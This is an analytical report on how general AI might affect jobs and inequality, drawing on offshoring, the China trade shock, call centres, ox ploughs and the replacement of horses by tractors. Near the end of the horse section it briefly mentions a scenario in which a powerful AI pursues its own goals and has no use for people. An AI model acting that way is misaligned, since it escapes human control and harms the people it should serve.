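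The record of this reference class is mixed. In 2007 an economist estimated that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, but over the next decade employment in those jobs grew about as fast as in others. Chinese imports eliminated perhaps one to two million American jobs, and the hardest-hit places were still worse off nine years after the competition levelled off.

### AI as a supply of remote workers

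Many office workers already receive instructions through a screen and send back finished files. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of tasks on a computer by itself, can work the same way, so the employer may not need to redesign anything first. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, writes in its June 2026 analysis *AI versus the China Shock* that if agents prove as capable as their makers suggest, replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an agent, though it doubts this will happen so quickly.

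The losses would also fall on particular groups. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) separates services that workers can deliver electronically with little loss of quality, such as writing code, from those that need the worker to be present, such as driving a taxi. This line has little to do with skill, since scientists and call centre operators fall on one side and surgeons and janitors on the other. A similar line separates the mental work that general AI could do from the work that needs a body.

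Forecasters who treat AI as a machine mostly ask how long firms take to learn to use it, but those who treat it as a cheaper worker also have to ask what happens to the people it replaces, because the country's gain depends on whether they find other work. Suppose that an American earns $50,000 a year for work that someone abroad will do for $15,000. If the American finds another job that produces $50,000, the country is $35,000 a year better off. If the American never works again, the country loses $50,000 of output a year and saves only $35,000, so it is $15,000 worse off.

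### Blinder's estimate

Alan Blinder, who had warned in 1997 that computers might bring a long and painful transition, set out ten years later to count the jobs that could leave the United States. He and a research assistant went through 817 occupations, using a database that describes what people do in each. They asked up to three questions:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? Dentists and farmers do, so their jobs cannot move.
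2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the team? Programmers and proofreaders don't, so their jobs can move easily.
3. If so, does the whole team have to stay in the country? A radio station does, but a factory can move with everyone in it.

They then scored how easily each occupation could move, on a scale up to 100.

| Blinder's group | Examples | Score | Jobs in 2004 (millions) |
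|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Programmers, data entry keyers | 76–100 | 8.2 |
| Offshorable | Most factory workers, credit analysts | 51–75 | 20.7 |
| Non-offshorable | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 26–50 | 8.8 |
| Highly non-offshorable | Dentists, taxi drivers | 0–25 | 92.6 |

The total depends on the cutoff. Counting only the top two groups gives 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2% of American employment. Blinder thought that was too strict because it left out travel agents and file clerks. Lowering the cutoff to a score of 37 gives 33.4 million jobs (25.6%), and including the whole third group gives 37.8 million (29.0%). His best guess was 26% to 29%.

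He called this an estimate of the jobs that could move within a decade or two, and he expected only a fraction of them to go. His scores had almost no correlation with the government's projections of job growth, and he suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than projected, a prediction that later data could test.

The scores were subjective, so Blinder paid a human resources professional to rate the same occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job could be moved offshore at all in 587 of 799 cases. Blinder and Krueger later ran a household survey for *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* and compared workers' own answers with the judgements of professional coders. Every measure put the share of offshorable jobs at roughly 25%. Estimates of how many jobs were exposed were therefore fairly consistent, but it was still unknown how many of those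 jobs would actually be offshored.

### What happened to those jobs

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with Census Bureau data on job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade. He found no relationship between how easy Blinder had rated a job to move and how fast it grew, and the result held across several versions of the test. Anthropic's 2026 study of jobs exposed to AI opens with this case as a reason for humility.

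Ozimek found that the exposed jobs had instead shifted toward working from home. The share of Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. The technology that let a firm in New York hire a programmer in Bangalore also let it hire one in Ohio. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, a website where firms hire remote freelancers. In Upwork's own data, American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, and clients elsewhere had hired about as many Americans as Indians over the previous five years. Ozimek attributes this to shared language and culture, and to the high productivity of American workers.

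Upwork had a commercial interest in good news about remote work. The comparison also doesn't show how fast the exposed occupations would have grown if their work couldn't have moved abroad. Some of the harm may have been lower pay rather than lost jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* argues that the option of hiring foreign workers holds down wages even when no firm uses it. Blinder found some support for this in 2004, before many service jobs had moved. The 5.7 million most offshorable jobs paid about 14% less than expected given their workers' education, though he found no clear penalty in any of the less exposed groups.

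An exposure score was a poor guide to job losses because it measured only whether a job could move, not the cost of managing people far away, the quality of their work or the firm's other uses for the same technology, such as hiring remote workers elsewhere in the country. Some of these obstacles would protect workers from AI too. The option of hiring elsewhere in the country would not, because an AI agent competes with programmers in Ohio as directly as with those in New York. Blinder's case is a good reason to expect job losses from AI to be well below exposure, though it is only weak evidence that there will be none.

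### The China shock

American imports from China grew quickly in the 1990s and faster after China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. Economists call the resulting loss of American manufacturing jobs the China shock. The loss surprised many of them, because they had expected laid-off workers to move to places with better jobs.

The best-known studies compare places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, divided the United States into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. (This is the trade economist Gordon Hanson, not Robin Hanson.) The study measured each industry's exposure by the rise in Chinese imports as a share of its output, and each zone's exposure by the industries its people worked in. Chinese footwear imports rose by 77 percentage points relative to the industry's output between 1991 and 2007, so a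 zone where a tenth of workers made shoes and nobody else faced Chinese competition would have an exposure of 7.7 points.

Autor and colleagues then compared more and less exposed zones between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that import competition cut the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the total fall. Few people moved away or found work in other industries. About 86% of the net loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate.

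Import competition from China levelled off in 2010, but the exposed zones still had fewer people in work and lower income per person in 2019. Cheaper goods made up for this in most of the country. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the paper, reports that 6.3% of Americans suffered a net loss of real income.

The number of jobs lost nationally is much less certain than the local damage. The Stanford summary attributes 59.3% of all manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to China. But *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, points out that the studies mainly show how some areas did relative to others. A 3% gap in jobs between exposed zones and the rest could mean that the exposed zones lost 3% while the others stood still, or that they lost 1% while the others gained 2% by using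 cheap Chinese parts. Bertrand (2021), in a published comment on the paper, doubts how much of the national decline the shock explains, but accepts that it may have done lasting damage to some communities. The Economic Innovation Group reports estimates of 1 to 2 million lost jobs, some of them at the factories' suppliers and customers.

### Who recovered

Places recovered better than the people who had lost their jobs. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, total employment in the exposed places more than recovered, although a smaller share of the population was working than before. The new jobs were outside manufacturing, and young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs took most of them. Very few went to former factory workers, who stayed in the same towns and mostly kept working but did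 not regain their lost earnings.

Workers' losses depended heavily on their pay. Over 16 years, low-wage manufacturing workers in the exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere. Middle-wage workers lost much less and the best-paid third almost nothing, because they moved to other firms and industries before the mass layoffs, while low-wage workers were more likely to stay until the layoffs came. Education also helped whole areas. In *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ozimek, now chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, notes that Raleigh and San Jose were among the most exposed places and did fine.

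For a forecast about AI, this means a local economy can look healthy again within a decade while most of the people who lost their jobs remain poorer. Employment totals for an area or industry would not show those workers' losses.

### The dispute of 2026

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *Is AI the new China shock* (2026) that AI is "following the same playbook". National unemployment stayed low after 2001 because services, exports and new businesses made up for much of the job loss. He expects AI likewise to destroy jobs in some sectors and to create more than enough to replace them.

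Slok may be right about the national total, but low unemployment is weak evidence that workers recovered. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and many people in the exposed towns had stopped looking.

David Autor himself expects AI to displace workers but thinks the comparison with the China trade shock is misleading. Gardels, in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, reports three of his reasons. First, Chinese imports hit particular towns, whereas AI will affect people everywhere. The country has already lost millions of clerical jobs without much notice because, as Autor says, "There is no clerical capital of America". Second, imports wiped out whole industries at once, while he expects AI to change the tasks within jobs. Third, imports only hurt the American firms they undercut, but AI will make many firms more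 productive. In *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg 2026), Fortune's account of the debate, Autor adds that firms' gains may still come at their workers' expense.

A shoe factory in 2002 couldn't delay Chinese competition, because its customers left whether or not it had a plan. A law firm can delay using AI for as long as its clients accept the old prices. The China shock is therefore a better guide to the speed of change in markets where a new company built around AI can undercut the existing ones than in hospitals, government offices and other places with little competition.

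The Economic Innovation Group tried to measure the differences. It counts workers as highly exposed to China if imports in their industry rose by at least 15 points relative to output between 1991 and 2007. For AI, it uses ratings of whether software could at least halve the time a task takes, and calculates the share of each job's tasks rated as exposed. The table uses the group's broadest definition of AI exposure, which includes workers with at least half of their tasks exposed.

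| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers highly exposed | 5% (about 6 million people) | 27% |
| Exposed workers with a high school diploma or less | About 60% | 17% |
| Exposed workers with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Exposed workers in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten hardest-hit areas, compared with the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

If a job counts as exposed to AI only when at least 90% of its tasks are exposed, fewer than 1% of workers hold exposed jobs. Under that definition, exposed workers are even better educated and better paid.

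The think tank concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that did well during the China shock. Layoffs and closures end about 30 million American jobs in an ordinary year, and most of those workers find new ones. The economy could therefore absorb a few million more losses if they were spread across the country. Lower interest rates can also help when the whole country loses jobs, though they do little for one struggling town.

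Cardiff Garcia, the podcast's host, objected that educated workers had recovered from a shock that fell mainly on other people, whereas AI would fall on them. Ozimek replied that they had also recovered faster from the Great Recession and the decline of coal mining, and that the best-educated third of workers have almost always had lower unemployment than the least-educated third since 1940. But in all of those cases most other skilled jobs remained. An engineer who left a computer factory in 2002 could go into software or management, but a programmer displaced by general AI would have to compete with it for those jobs too. The evidence on education is therefore a better guide to the effects of AI that affects a few occupations than to those of general AI.

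The same is true of the 27%, which rests on ratings of what language models could do with additional software. General AI could by definition do nearly all mental work, so it would put more workers in the exposed group.

The Economic Innovation Group thinks a shock that is both faster and larger is unlikely, because data centres take time to build and the price of computing equipment is rising at its fastest rate since 1959. It also expects that AI able to replace so many workers would bring rapid growth, making it easier to find them new jobs. But it concedes that a shock large enough to upend the labour market overnight would have no precedent, which would make comparisons with the China shock or any other "pointless".

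General AI could go on sale and still take years to replace people, if there were too few chips to run it or customers preferred a human. The China shock remains informative about that slower case, but it is of very little use for forecasting a world in which most office workers lose their jobs within two years.

### Call centres

Call centre workers face competition from both workers abroad and AI. Blinder put answering customers' queries among the easiest jobs to send abroad, and many of these jobs went to countries such as the Philippines and India. AI chatbots can now answer some of the same queries.

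*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, put call centre jobs worldwide 5.3% below their December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT, but afterwards they stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing.

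The workers who leave mostly do badly, as low-wage factory workers did. In those middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan. He points out that firms might have hired more without AI, so this growth doesn't show that AI has had no effect. The wider outsourcing industry has also cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious plan, since the new target requires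 growth of about 4% a year and the industry grew by 3.7% in 2025. American proposals to bring call centres home may also be discouraging hiring.

Both sets of figures can be right, because if firms cut call centres in rich countries first, some of the remaining work may still move to cheaper places. AI could help it move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software handles the language barrier.

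A fall of 5.3% in less than three years is about 2% a year. At that pace the industry would lose a third of its jobs in twenty years, which is serious but gradual. The chatbots that caused the fall were much weaker than general AI, so this pace is closer to a lower limit than to a central forecast.

### The four quantities

Neither offshoring nor import competition fits the adoption measure well, since nobody counted the firms that sent work abroad. For China, the table uses the time until import competition levelled off in 2010. Half of the rise must have come before then, so this is an upper limit on the time it took to reach half.

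| Quantity | Offshorable jobs after 2007 | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Years to half of eventual users | Unknown | Under 19 from 1991, or under 9 from 2001 |
| Productivity lag | None visible | None that anyone has traced to imports |
| Peak addition to yearly growth | No estimate | No estimate; probably a small national gain |
| Share forced to adjust | No visible effect on job growth, with 22% to 29% of jobs exposed | About 5% of workers highly exposed; lost jobs equal to 1% to 2% of workers |

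The entry for growth reflects the studies' focus on local harm. Gordon Hanson said in an interview about the 2021 paper that nothing in it challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP. A forecaster can therefore learn much more from this class about who loses than about how much richer the country becomes.

It also gives a rough ratio of lost jobs to exposed workers. One to two million jobs were lost and six million workers were highly exposed, a ratio of between a sixth and a third. In Blinder's case the ratio was close to zero. At least half of the tasks of 27% of American workers are exposed to AI, so these ratios imply that between almost none and 9% of American workers would lose their jobs. The range is crude because a rise in imports and a list of tasks measure exposure in different ways, and because general AI would expose more than 27% of workers.

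If general AI went on sale in 2030 and spread as Chinese competition did, the pressure on jobs would stop growing between 2039 and 2049. The workers it displaced could still be earning less a decade after that.

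## What the domestication of animals predicts

Draft animals were the first large supply of non-human labour. Once farmers had trained oxen to pull ploughs, and later horses to haul goods, they could get heavy work done without finding more people. An ox also resembles an AI agent in a way that a steam engine doesn't, because it can walk across a field with only light supervision.

Writers on AI draw two analogies from this history and often mix them. In the first, people are the farmers and AI is the ox, so the outcome depends on who owns the oxen and the land. This analogy predicts higher output and a lasting rise in inequality, spread over many centuries. In the second, people are the horses and AI is the tractor, so the outcome depends on whether people's work still earns more than their upkeep costs. This analogy predicts that demand for human work will keep rising, perhaps for decades,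 and then collapse within about forty years.

### How ox ploughs made land scarce

The first farmers of western Asia and Europe grew cereals on small plots that they hoed, weeded and manured by hand. Land was plentiful, so a household's harvest depended mainly on how much work it could do. In *The Farming-Inequality Nexus*, Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles call this labour-limited farming. They estimate that a farmer with a team of oxen could prepare as much land as 2 to 15 people with hoes, depending on the soil, the terrain and above all the quality of the animals. Where specialized ox teams came into use, land became the scarce input and farming became land-limited.

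Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, express the change in a formula:

output = *B* × (*m* + *T*)^*φ* × (*x* + *L*)^(1 − *φ*)

Here *T* is land and *L* is human work. Manure, *m*, counts as the extra land it is worth, and the work of the oxen, *x*, counts as the human work it replaces. *B* stands for how productive the method is, and *φ*, a number between 0 and 1, for how much land matters to the harvest. The formula implies that

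value of extra land relative to extra labour = *φ* / (1 − *φ*) × (*x* + *L*) / (*m* + *T*)

Suppose *φ* is one half, and a household has 10 units of labour, 2 hectares of land and manure worth another 2 hectares. The ratio is 10/4, or 2.5. The household then buys oxen that do 50 units of work and farms 10 hectares without manure, which raises the ratio to 60/10, or 6. It has five times as much land, which would normally make an extra hectare less valuable, yet land is worth more than twice as much relative to labour as before. If *B* stays the same, output almost quadruples while the value of an extra hour of human work falls by about a third.

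An ox team ate as much barley as a farmer set aside for the next year's seed, and it was worth keeping only on a farm of at least five hectares. Bowles and Fochesato therefore think that richer households bought teams first and then took over their neighbours' land, which was worth more to someone with oxen. A team could plough far more than one family could harvest, so the neighbours found work as tenants or harvest hands. Nobody recorded any of this, and they call their account conjectural.

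Land and animals also pass to children more reliably than strength or skill does. Among recent hoe farmers, parents who own 10% more than others have children who own about 1% more. Among plough farmers and herders, the figure is about 6%.

### Measuring ancient inequality

Bogaard and colleagues tested the idea on 39 sites in western Asia and Europe, dating from the tenth millennium BC to the first millennium AD. They divided the sites into 90 site-phases, each covering one period at one site. For each phase, they used the sizes of houses and stores and the goods in graves to estimate a Gini coefficient for wealth inequality among households, which is 0 if every household is equally wealthy and 1 if one household owns everything.

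The researchers worked out how people had farmed from weed seeds and from the carbon and nitrogen in preserved grain, which show how heavily farmers weeded and manured their fields. This evidence is separate from house sizes, so they did not class a site as land-limited just because it had a few very large houses.

The average Gini coefficient was 0.316 higher in the land-limited economies (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.376). In a summary for the Stone Centre, a research centre on inequality, the team describes this as a doubling and links it to the arrival of ox-drawn ploughs about 6,000 years ago.

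That comparison probably overstates the effect of ploughs, because many of the later land-limited sites had rulers as well as oxen. Bowles and Fochesato separate the effect of ploughs from that of proto-states, which were early governments that ruled partly through kinship and had no monopoly on force.

| Society | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Labour-limited farming, no state | 0.355 |
| Land-limited farming, no state | 0.577 |
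| Land-limited farming, proto-state | 0.706 |
| Roman Empire, with slavery | 0.83 |

The change in farming is associated with a rise of 0.222, or 63%, in the coefficient, which doubles only when there is also a proto-state. Even the 63% rise rests on only 16 land-limited sites without a state. The earliest of these are in Bulgaria, where the scarce form of wealth was salt or copper, not ploughed land.

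### Why inequality came so late

Large, lasting differences in wealth appeared at least four thousand years after farming began. Bowles and Fochesato attribute much of the delay to communities that resisted inequality. At Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in Anatolia, only 30% of households had a big millstone, and people smashed these stones when they left a house, long before the stones wore out. The archaeologist who studied them thinks people did this to stop families from passing them on.

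When inequality did rise, it rose quickly by ancient standards. Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, says it doubled across a wide range of societies within a thousand years. He and Fochesato suspect this rise would have faded if proto-states had not protected the new owners. In ancient Thailand, for example, families who controlled the bronze trade stayed rich for about eight generations and then lost their advantage.

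The Americas offer a comparison because they had almost no large domesticated animals. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler and his colleagues found smaller wealth differences there than in Eurasia, and think the lack of these animals is the best single explanation. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* reports that, in one dataset covering both regions, Eurasian inequality levelled off about 2,500 years after farming began and then climbed, while American inequality did not. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of oxen.

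More recent work has weakened the case for the plough in particular. According to Oxford's School of Archaeology, a project led by Bogaard and Kohler studied about 47,000 houses at more than 1,700 settlements and found that inequality tended to grow wherever land became scarce, including places without draft animals, where terraces and irrigation made some plots very valuable. A few societies that farmed this way, such as Teotihuacan in Mexico, avoided extreme inequality through the way they governed themselves. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* finds no clear correlation in time between the use of draft animals and unequal housing.

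The archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The mismeasure of human history?*, doubts the measurements. Some peoples of north-western California made rich graves to prevent inherited wealth, burying a chief's treasures with him so that his heirs would have to start again. Iroquoian longhouses were large and full of stores, but women's collectives managed them. Large houses on the Pacific Northwest Coast held nobles, commoners and hereditary slaves. The people of that coast did not farm, yet perhaps a quarter of them were slaves. Wengrow also objects that Tepe Gawra, a mound of two hectares, counts as much in the data as Tell Brak, a city of 130 hectares.

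His examples of slavery without farming, and of African kingdoms whose wealth was in cattle that pulled no ploughs, show that ploughs were not necessary for lasting inequality. The examples still fit the broader idea that inequality lasts where people can own and inherit whatever is scarce. The objections to using graves and houses as evidence are harder to answer, because averaging over more sites doesn't remove an error that they all share. Bowles and Fochesato grant that the numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for a single archaeological Gini coefficient is 0.377 wide on average, wider than the 0.222 difference they attribute to the change in farming.

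Bowles calls the ox and plough a "Neolithic robot" that displaced workers and enriched its owners. He thinks AI could raise inequality in the same way, but that the outcome depends on politics, specifically on whether elites gain more power and more control over the technology. For general AI, the counterpart of land would be whatever stays scarce once mental work is cheap, perhaps computing equipment, electricity or building sites. The farming analogy is therefore more useful for forecasting who would gain from general AI than when the transition would happen.

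### A century of rising demand for horses

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, as the economist Brian Albrecht recounts in *You are not a horse* (2026). The human population grew about as fast, so there was roughly one horse for every four people in both years, even though railways and steamships had taken over most long-distance transport in between.

Steam eliminated some of the work horses did. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway opened, and by 1833 only one was left. But trains carried far more goods and passengers than coaches had, which all had to get to and from the station. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

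The historian Matthew Lowenstein, discussing his paper on the obsolescence of the horse with the Hoover Institution, notes that people had predicted that canals, railways and even bicycles would replace the horse. They were right that machines could eventually replace horses, he says, but underestimated how hard it would be. As long as machines did only part of the work, economic growth created more of the work they didn't do.

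The petrol engine ended this pattern because it did not need a track, but the change took decades. The tractors of the early 1900s were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. Farms also needed paved roads, trucks and combine harvesters before they could give up horses altogether. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1950 the number of horses was about 70% below its peak, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. That was a fall of almost nine-tenths in forty years, or about 5% a year.

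Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. Suppose that in a day a tractor can plough 10 acres or haul 60 loads, and a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 3 loads. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul 6 loads and the horse only 3, so the horse should plough. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 6 more loads. If a load earns 10 cents, the horse is worth 60 cents a day. If it costs 80 cents a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but a horse still needed a stable, a vet and the farmer's time.

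### Leontief's warning

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether "humans could go the way of horses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He had been making the comparison since the 1960s. When he wrote about it in 1982, American unemployment was above 10%, and he thought each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. Unemployment soon fell, and it has stayed well below 10% in most years since. Two Goldman Sachs analysts, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, returned to his question in January 2026. They estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours and concluded that people should be concerned, but not too much.

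The failure of Leontief's forecast is weak evidence against the analogy. Forecasts that machines would replace horses had been failing since the 1830s, and a forecaster in 1900 who concluded from that record that they never would would have been wrong within about twenty years. Before the decline starts, workers whom machines will eventually replace can have the same history as workers whom machines will never replace.

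The usual economic argument for optimism has a similar problem. Machines make goods cheaper, which leaves consumers money for other things, and making those things employs the displaced workers. Joel Mokyr and two co-authors made a historical version of this argument in 2015. A reply published by the World Economic Forum (2015) objects that the argument would work just as well for horses, whose "wages" were oats, apples and grooming. An optimist therefore has to explain what people have that horses lacked.

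### Would AI be a perfect substitute for people?

Much of the current debate concerns whether AI would be a perfect substitute for human workers. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) explains in *What About The Horses?* that a perfect substitute must be able to do every task and must also replace human workers at the same rate in each. If an AI system can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute, and it is worth leaving some of the economics to people.

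Tabarrok is responding to a model by Matthew Barnett that counts each AI worker as one more human worker. If billions of workers join the economy and share the same buildings and machines, each worker adds less, so wages fall. Wages recover only when investors have supplied enough new equipment, which could take a long time.

In Tabarrok's view, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were about a hundred times better at everything. AI is much more uneven, superb at arithmetic but poor at moving through physical space. He points out that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. He also thinks people have advantages no horse had, because they can use new technology, switch to new kinds of work and own the AI systems. He concedes that imperfect substitution doesn't guarantee good wages, since the price of what people produce might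 fall faster than their output rises.

The history of the tractor does not fit his account of horses well. For about twenty years tractors could plough but not weed, yet horse numbers began to fall before the Farmall, which could do both, went on sale. Engines replaced horses by becoming cheaper at one task after another, until the remaining tasks no longer justified the cost of keeping horses. AI could replace people in the same way without ever being a perfect substitute for them.

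Albrecht agrees that perfect substitution would lead to an economy run entirely by AI, but says that this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution. For demand for human labour to fall to zero, he argues, no dollar that anyone spends could pay a person at any stage of production, from the farm to the shop. He thinks this unlikely, because people who save money on automated goods tend to spend it on services such as restaurants and health care, where wages are a large part of the price. Horses had no similar source of demand for their labour.

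Albrecht also gives a rough lower limit for labour's share of income. If AI takes over 85% of the economy, and people do at least 30% of the work in the remaining 15%, labour's share is at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. He means this to be reassuring, but zero is a strange standard, since horse numbers did not fall to zero either. Labour now receives about two-thirds of income, so a fall to 4.5% would be a drop of 93%, slightly more than the fall in horse numbers. Albrecht is right that wages can rise while labour's share falls, but in this example total wages would fall unless the economy became about fifteen times as large.

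The economist Philip Trammell doubts that spending will stay with human services. He argues that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with them for people's money and time. He compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to below 20% as other drinks multiplied. Albrecht answers that the new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. He cites research attributing more than 75% of the historical shift towards services to rising incomes, which suggests that people want more services as they get richer. That research covers a period when only people could provide most services, so it can't settle what people will want when AI can provide them too.

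*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how total labour income depends on competing rates of change. Labour income falls as the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. It rises as people become more productive in the tasks they keep, and as the rest of the economy makes those tasks more valuable. If the human tasks shrink by 7% a year, the other two forces together must add at least 7% a year, or total labour income will fall. Showing that some human work will remain therefore doesn't settle whether labour income will fall.

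For people who do physical work, general AI might resemble the railway more than the tractor, because it would take over mental work and make physical work more valuable, at least until robots become cheap. Tabarrok says the case to worry about is one where AI stops getting smarter while robotics improves greatly. Machines would then be good enough to replace most workers but would add little to growth.

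The analogy also fails on ownership. Horses had no savings, votes or property, and their owners decided how many to breed. People who lose their jobs remain part of the population, and some will own shares in the companies that replaced them. Lowenstein instead uses the horse as a model of what could happen if a powerful AI pursued its own goals and had no use for people. That is a question about whether people would keep control, which we can't answer by forecasting wages.

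### The four quantities

The dates for the ox plough are very uncertain. The Stone Centre summary puts its introduction at about 6,000 years ago. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* gives 3500 BCE for western Asia, and either 3700 or 1500 BCE for Europe. Bogaard and colleagues note that people used cattle for pulling long before any of these dates, and think the later change was the spread of specialized plough oxen. The two European dates differ by 2,200 years, so we can't tell how long inequality took to rise after the plough arrived there, or even whether the plough came first.

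No one has measured how much the plough added to growth, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. If ploughing became fifteen times as fast over a thousand years, its productivity grew by about 0.27% a year. Ploughing was only one part of farm work, so the effect on the whole economy must have been smaller.

| Quantity | Ox ploughs (people as farmers) | Petrol engines (people as horses) |
|---|---|---|
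| Years to half of eventual users | Unknown, probably many centuries | About 30 to 50, from the first petrol tractors until half the horses had gone |
| Productivity lag | Unknown; lasting inequality came at least 4,000 years after farming began | No separate estimate; horse numbers began to fall after 10 to 20 years |
| Peak addition to yearly growth | Less than 0.3 points | No separate estimate |
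| Share forced to adjust | Probably most farming households where ploughs spread, over centuries | Almost nine-tenths of horses |

The farmer analogy gives no usable date, but the horse analogy gives several, depending on which machine general AI resembles. If ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to the crude tractors of the early 1900s, demand for human work would start falling between 2032 and 2042 and be about 70% lower by sometime between 2062 and 2072. If general AI corresponds to the Farmall tractor and goes on sale in 2030, demand would be about 70% lower by about 2056.

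## Comparing AI with each precedent

Computing took forty years to raise productivity growth because there were few computers at first and firms needed time to reorganize around them. Computing is a good precedent for AI only to the extent that those causes apply again. The fact that both run on chips is a weak reason to compare them, since chips had little to do with the delay.

For every precedent, a feature belongs in the comparison if it helped make the change fast or slow, or broad or narrow. Speed depended mostly on whether the change needed new physical plant, how much firms had to reorganize, how fast the price fell, and whether the new technology could help install itself. Breadth depended on which tasks the change reached, whether it replaced people or assisted them, how concentrated the losses were, and whether new work remained for people to do.

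The table uses the tractor in place of the domestication of animals because the dates for the ox plough are too uncertain to show what sped up its spread. It has no column for the rise in the world growth rate because that was not something people bought or installed.

| Feature | Steam | Electricity | Computing | Offshoring and imports | Tractors replacing horses | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
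| New physical plant | Yes: engines, boilers, railway track | Yes: power stations, lines, new factories | Some: machines that fitted into existing offices | Little at home: the plant was abroad | Yes: tractors, trucks, paved roads | Little for users, a lot for suppliers, who need data centres |
| Reorganization | Some: an engine could replace a water wheel, but railways were new businesses | A lot: the gains came from new factory layouts | A lot: firms changed procedures and training | Little: the same task, done elsewhere | Some: farms switched one job at a time | Little where people already work remotely, a lot elsewhere |
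| Fall in price | Slow: about 2% a year from 1830 to 1910 | Slow until 1902, then 7% to 10% a year | Fast: about a third a year for personal computers in 1997 | Immediate: foreign labour was already cheaper | Unclear: cheaper hay also helped horses compete | Unknown: nobody yet sells AI that meets the definition |
| Help with its own installation | No: engineers fitted each engine | No: a motor could not redesign a factory | A little: engineers used computers to design computers | Yes: foreign suppliers could find customers and solve problems | No: farmers had to learn to use them | Probably, for the mental part of the work |
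| Tasks reached | Pumping, driving machines, haulage | Most factory work, later farms | Records, calculation, text | Goods that ship and services that travel by wire | Ploughing, weeding, hauling | Nearly all mental work |
| Replaced or assisted | Both: mills ruined hand-loom weavers and employed engineers | Mostly assisted: motors replaced shafts and belts | Both: clerical jobs disappeared while other staff worked faster | Replaced: someone abroad did the whole task | Replaced: few farm horses were left by 1960 | Able to replace, since it could do whole jobs |
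| Concentration of losses | High: particular trades, such as weaving | Unknown: nobody counted the lost jobs | Low: clerical workers lived everywhere | High for imports: a few areas took most of the damage | Near total: most horses did work that engines took over | Low by place, high among office workers |
| New work remained | Yes: engineering and railway jobs | Yes: new job titles kept entering the census | Yes: software and technical support | Yes, but few displaced workers got it | No: horses could not change trades | Physical work, and services where customers want a person |

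In the speed rows, the closest precedent for general AI depends on the kind of work. For work that people already receive and return through a screen, general AI matches offshoring on plant, reorganization and help with installation. For work that needs a licence, a physical body or a new building, general AI looks more like electricity.

The first row also depends on who pays for the equipment. Firms can rent AI by the month, but its suppliers have to build the infrastructure. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on a Goldman Sachs tracker, reports that American investment in AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1% of GDP. By 1855, total investment in British railways had reached about 30% of a year's GDP. At the current rate, the extra spending on AI would take about 14 years to match that share, and chips wear out much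 sooner than track.

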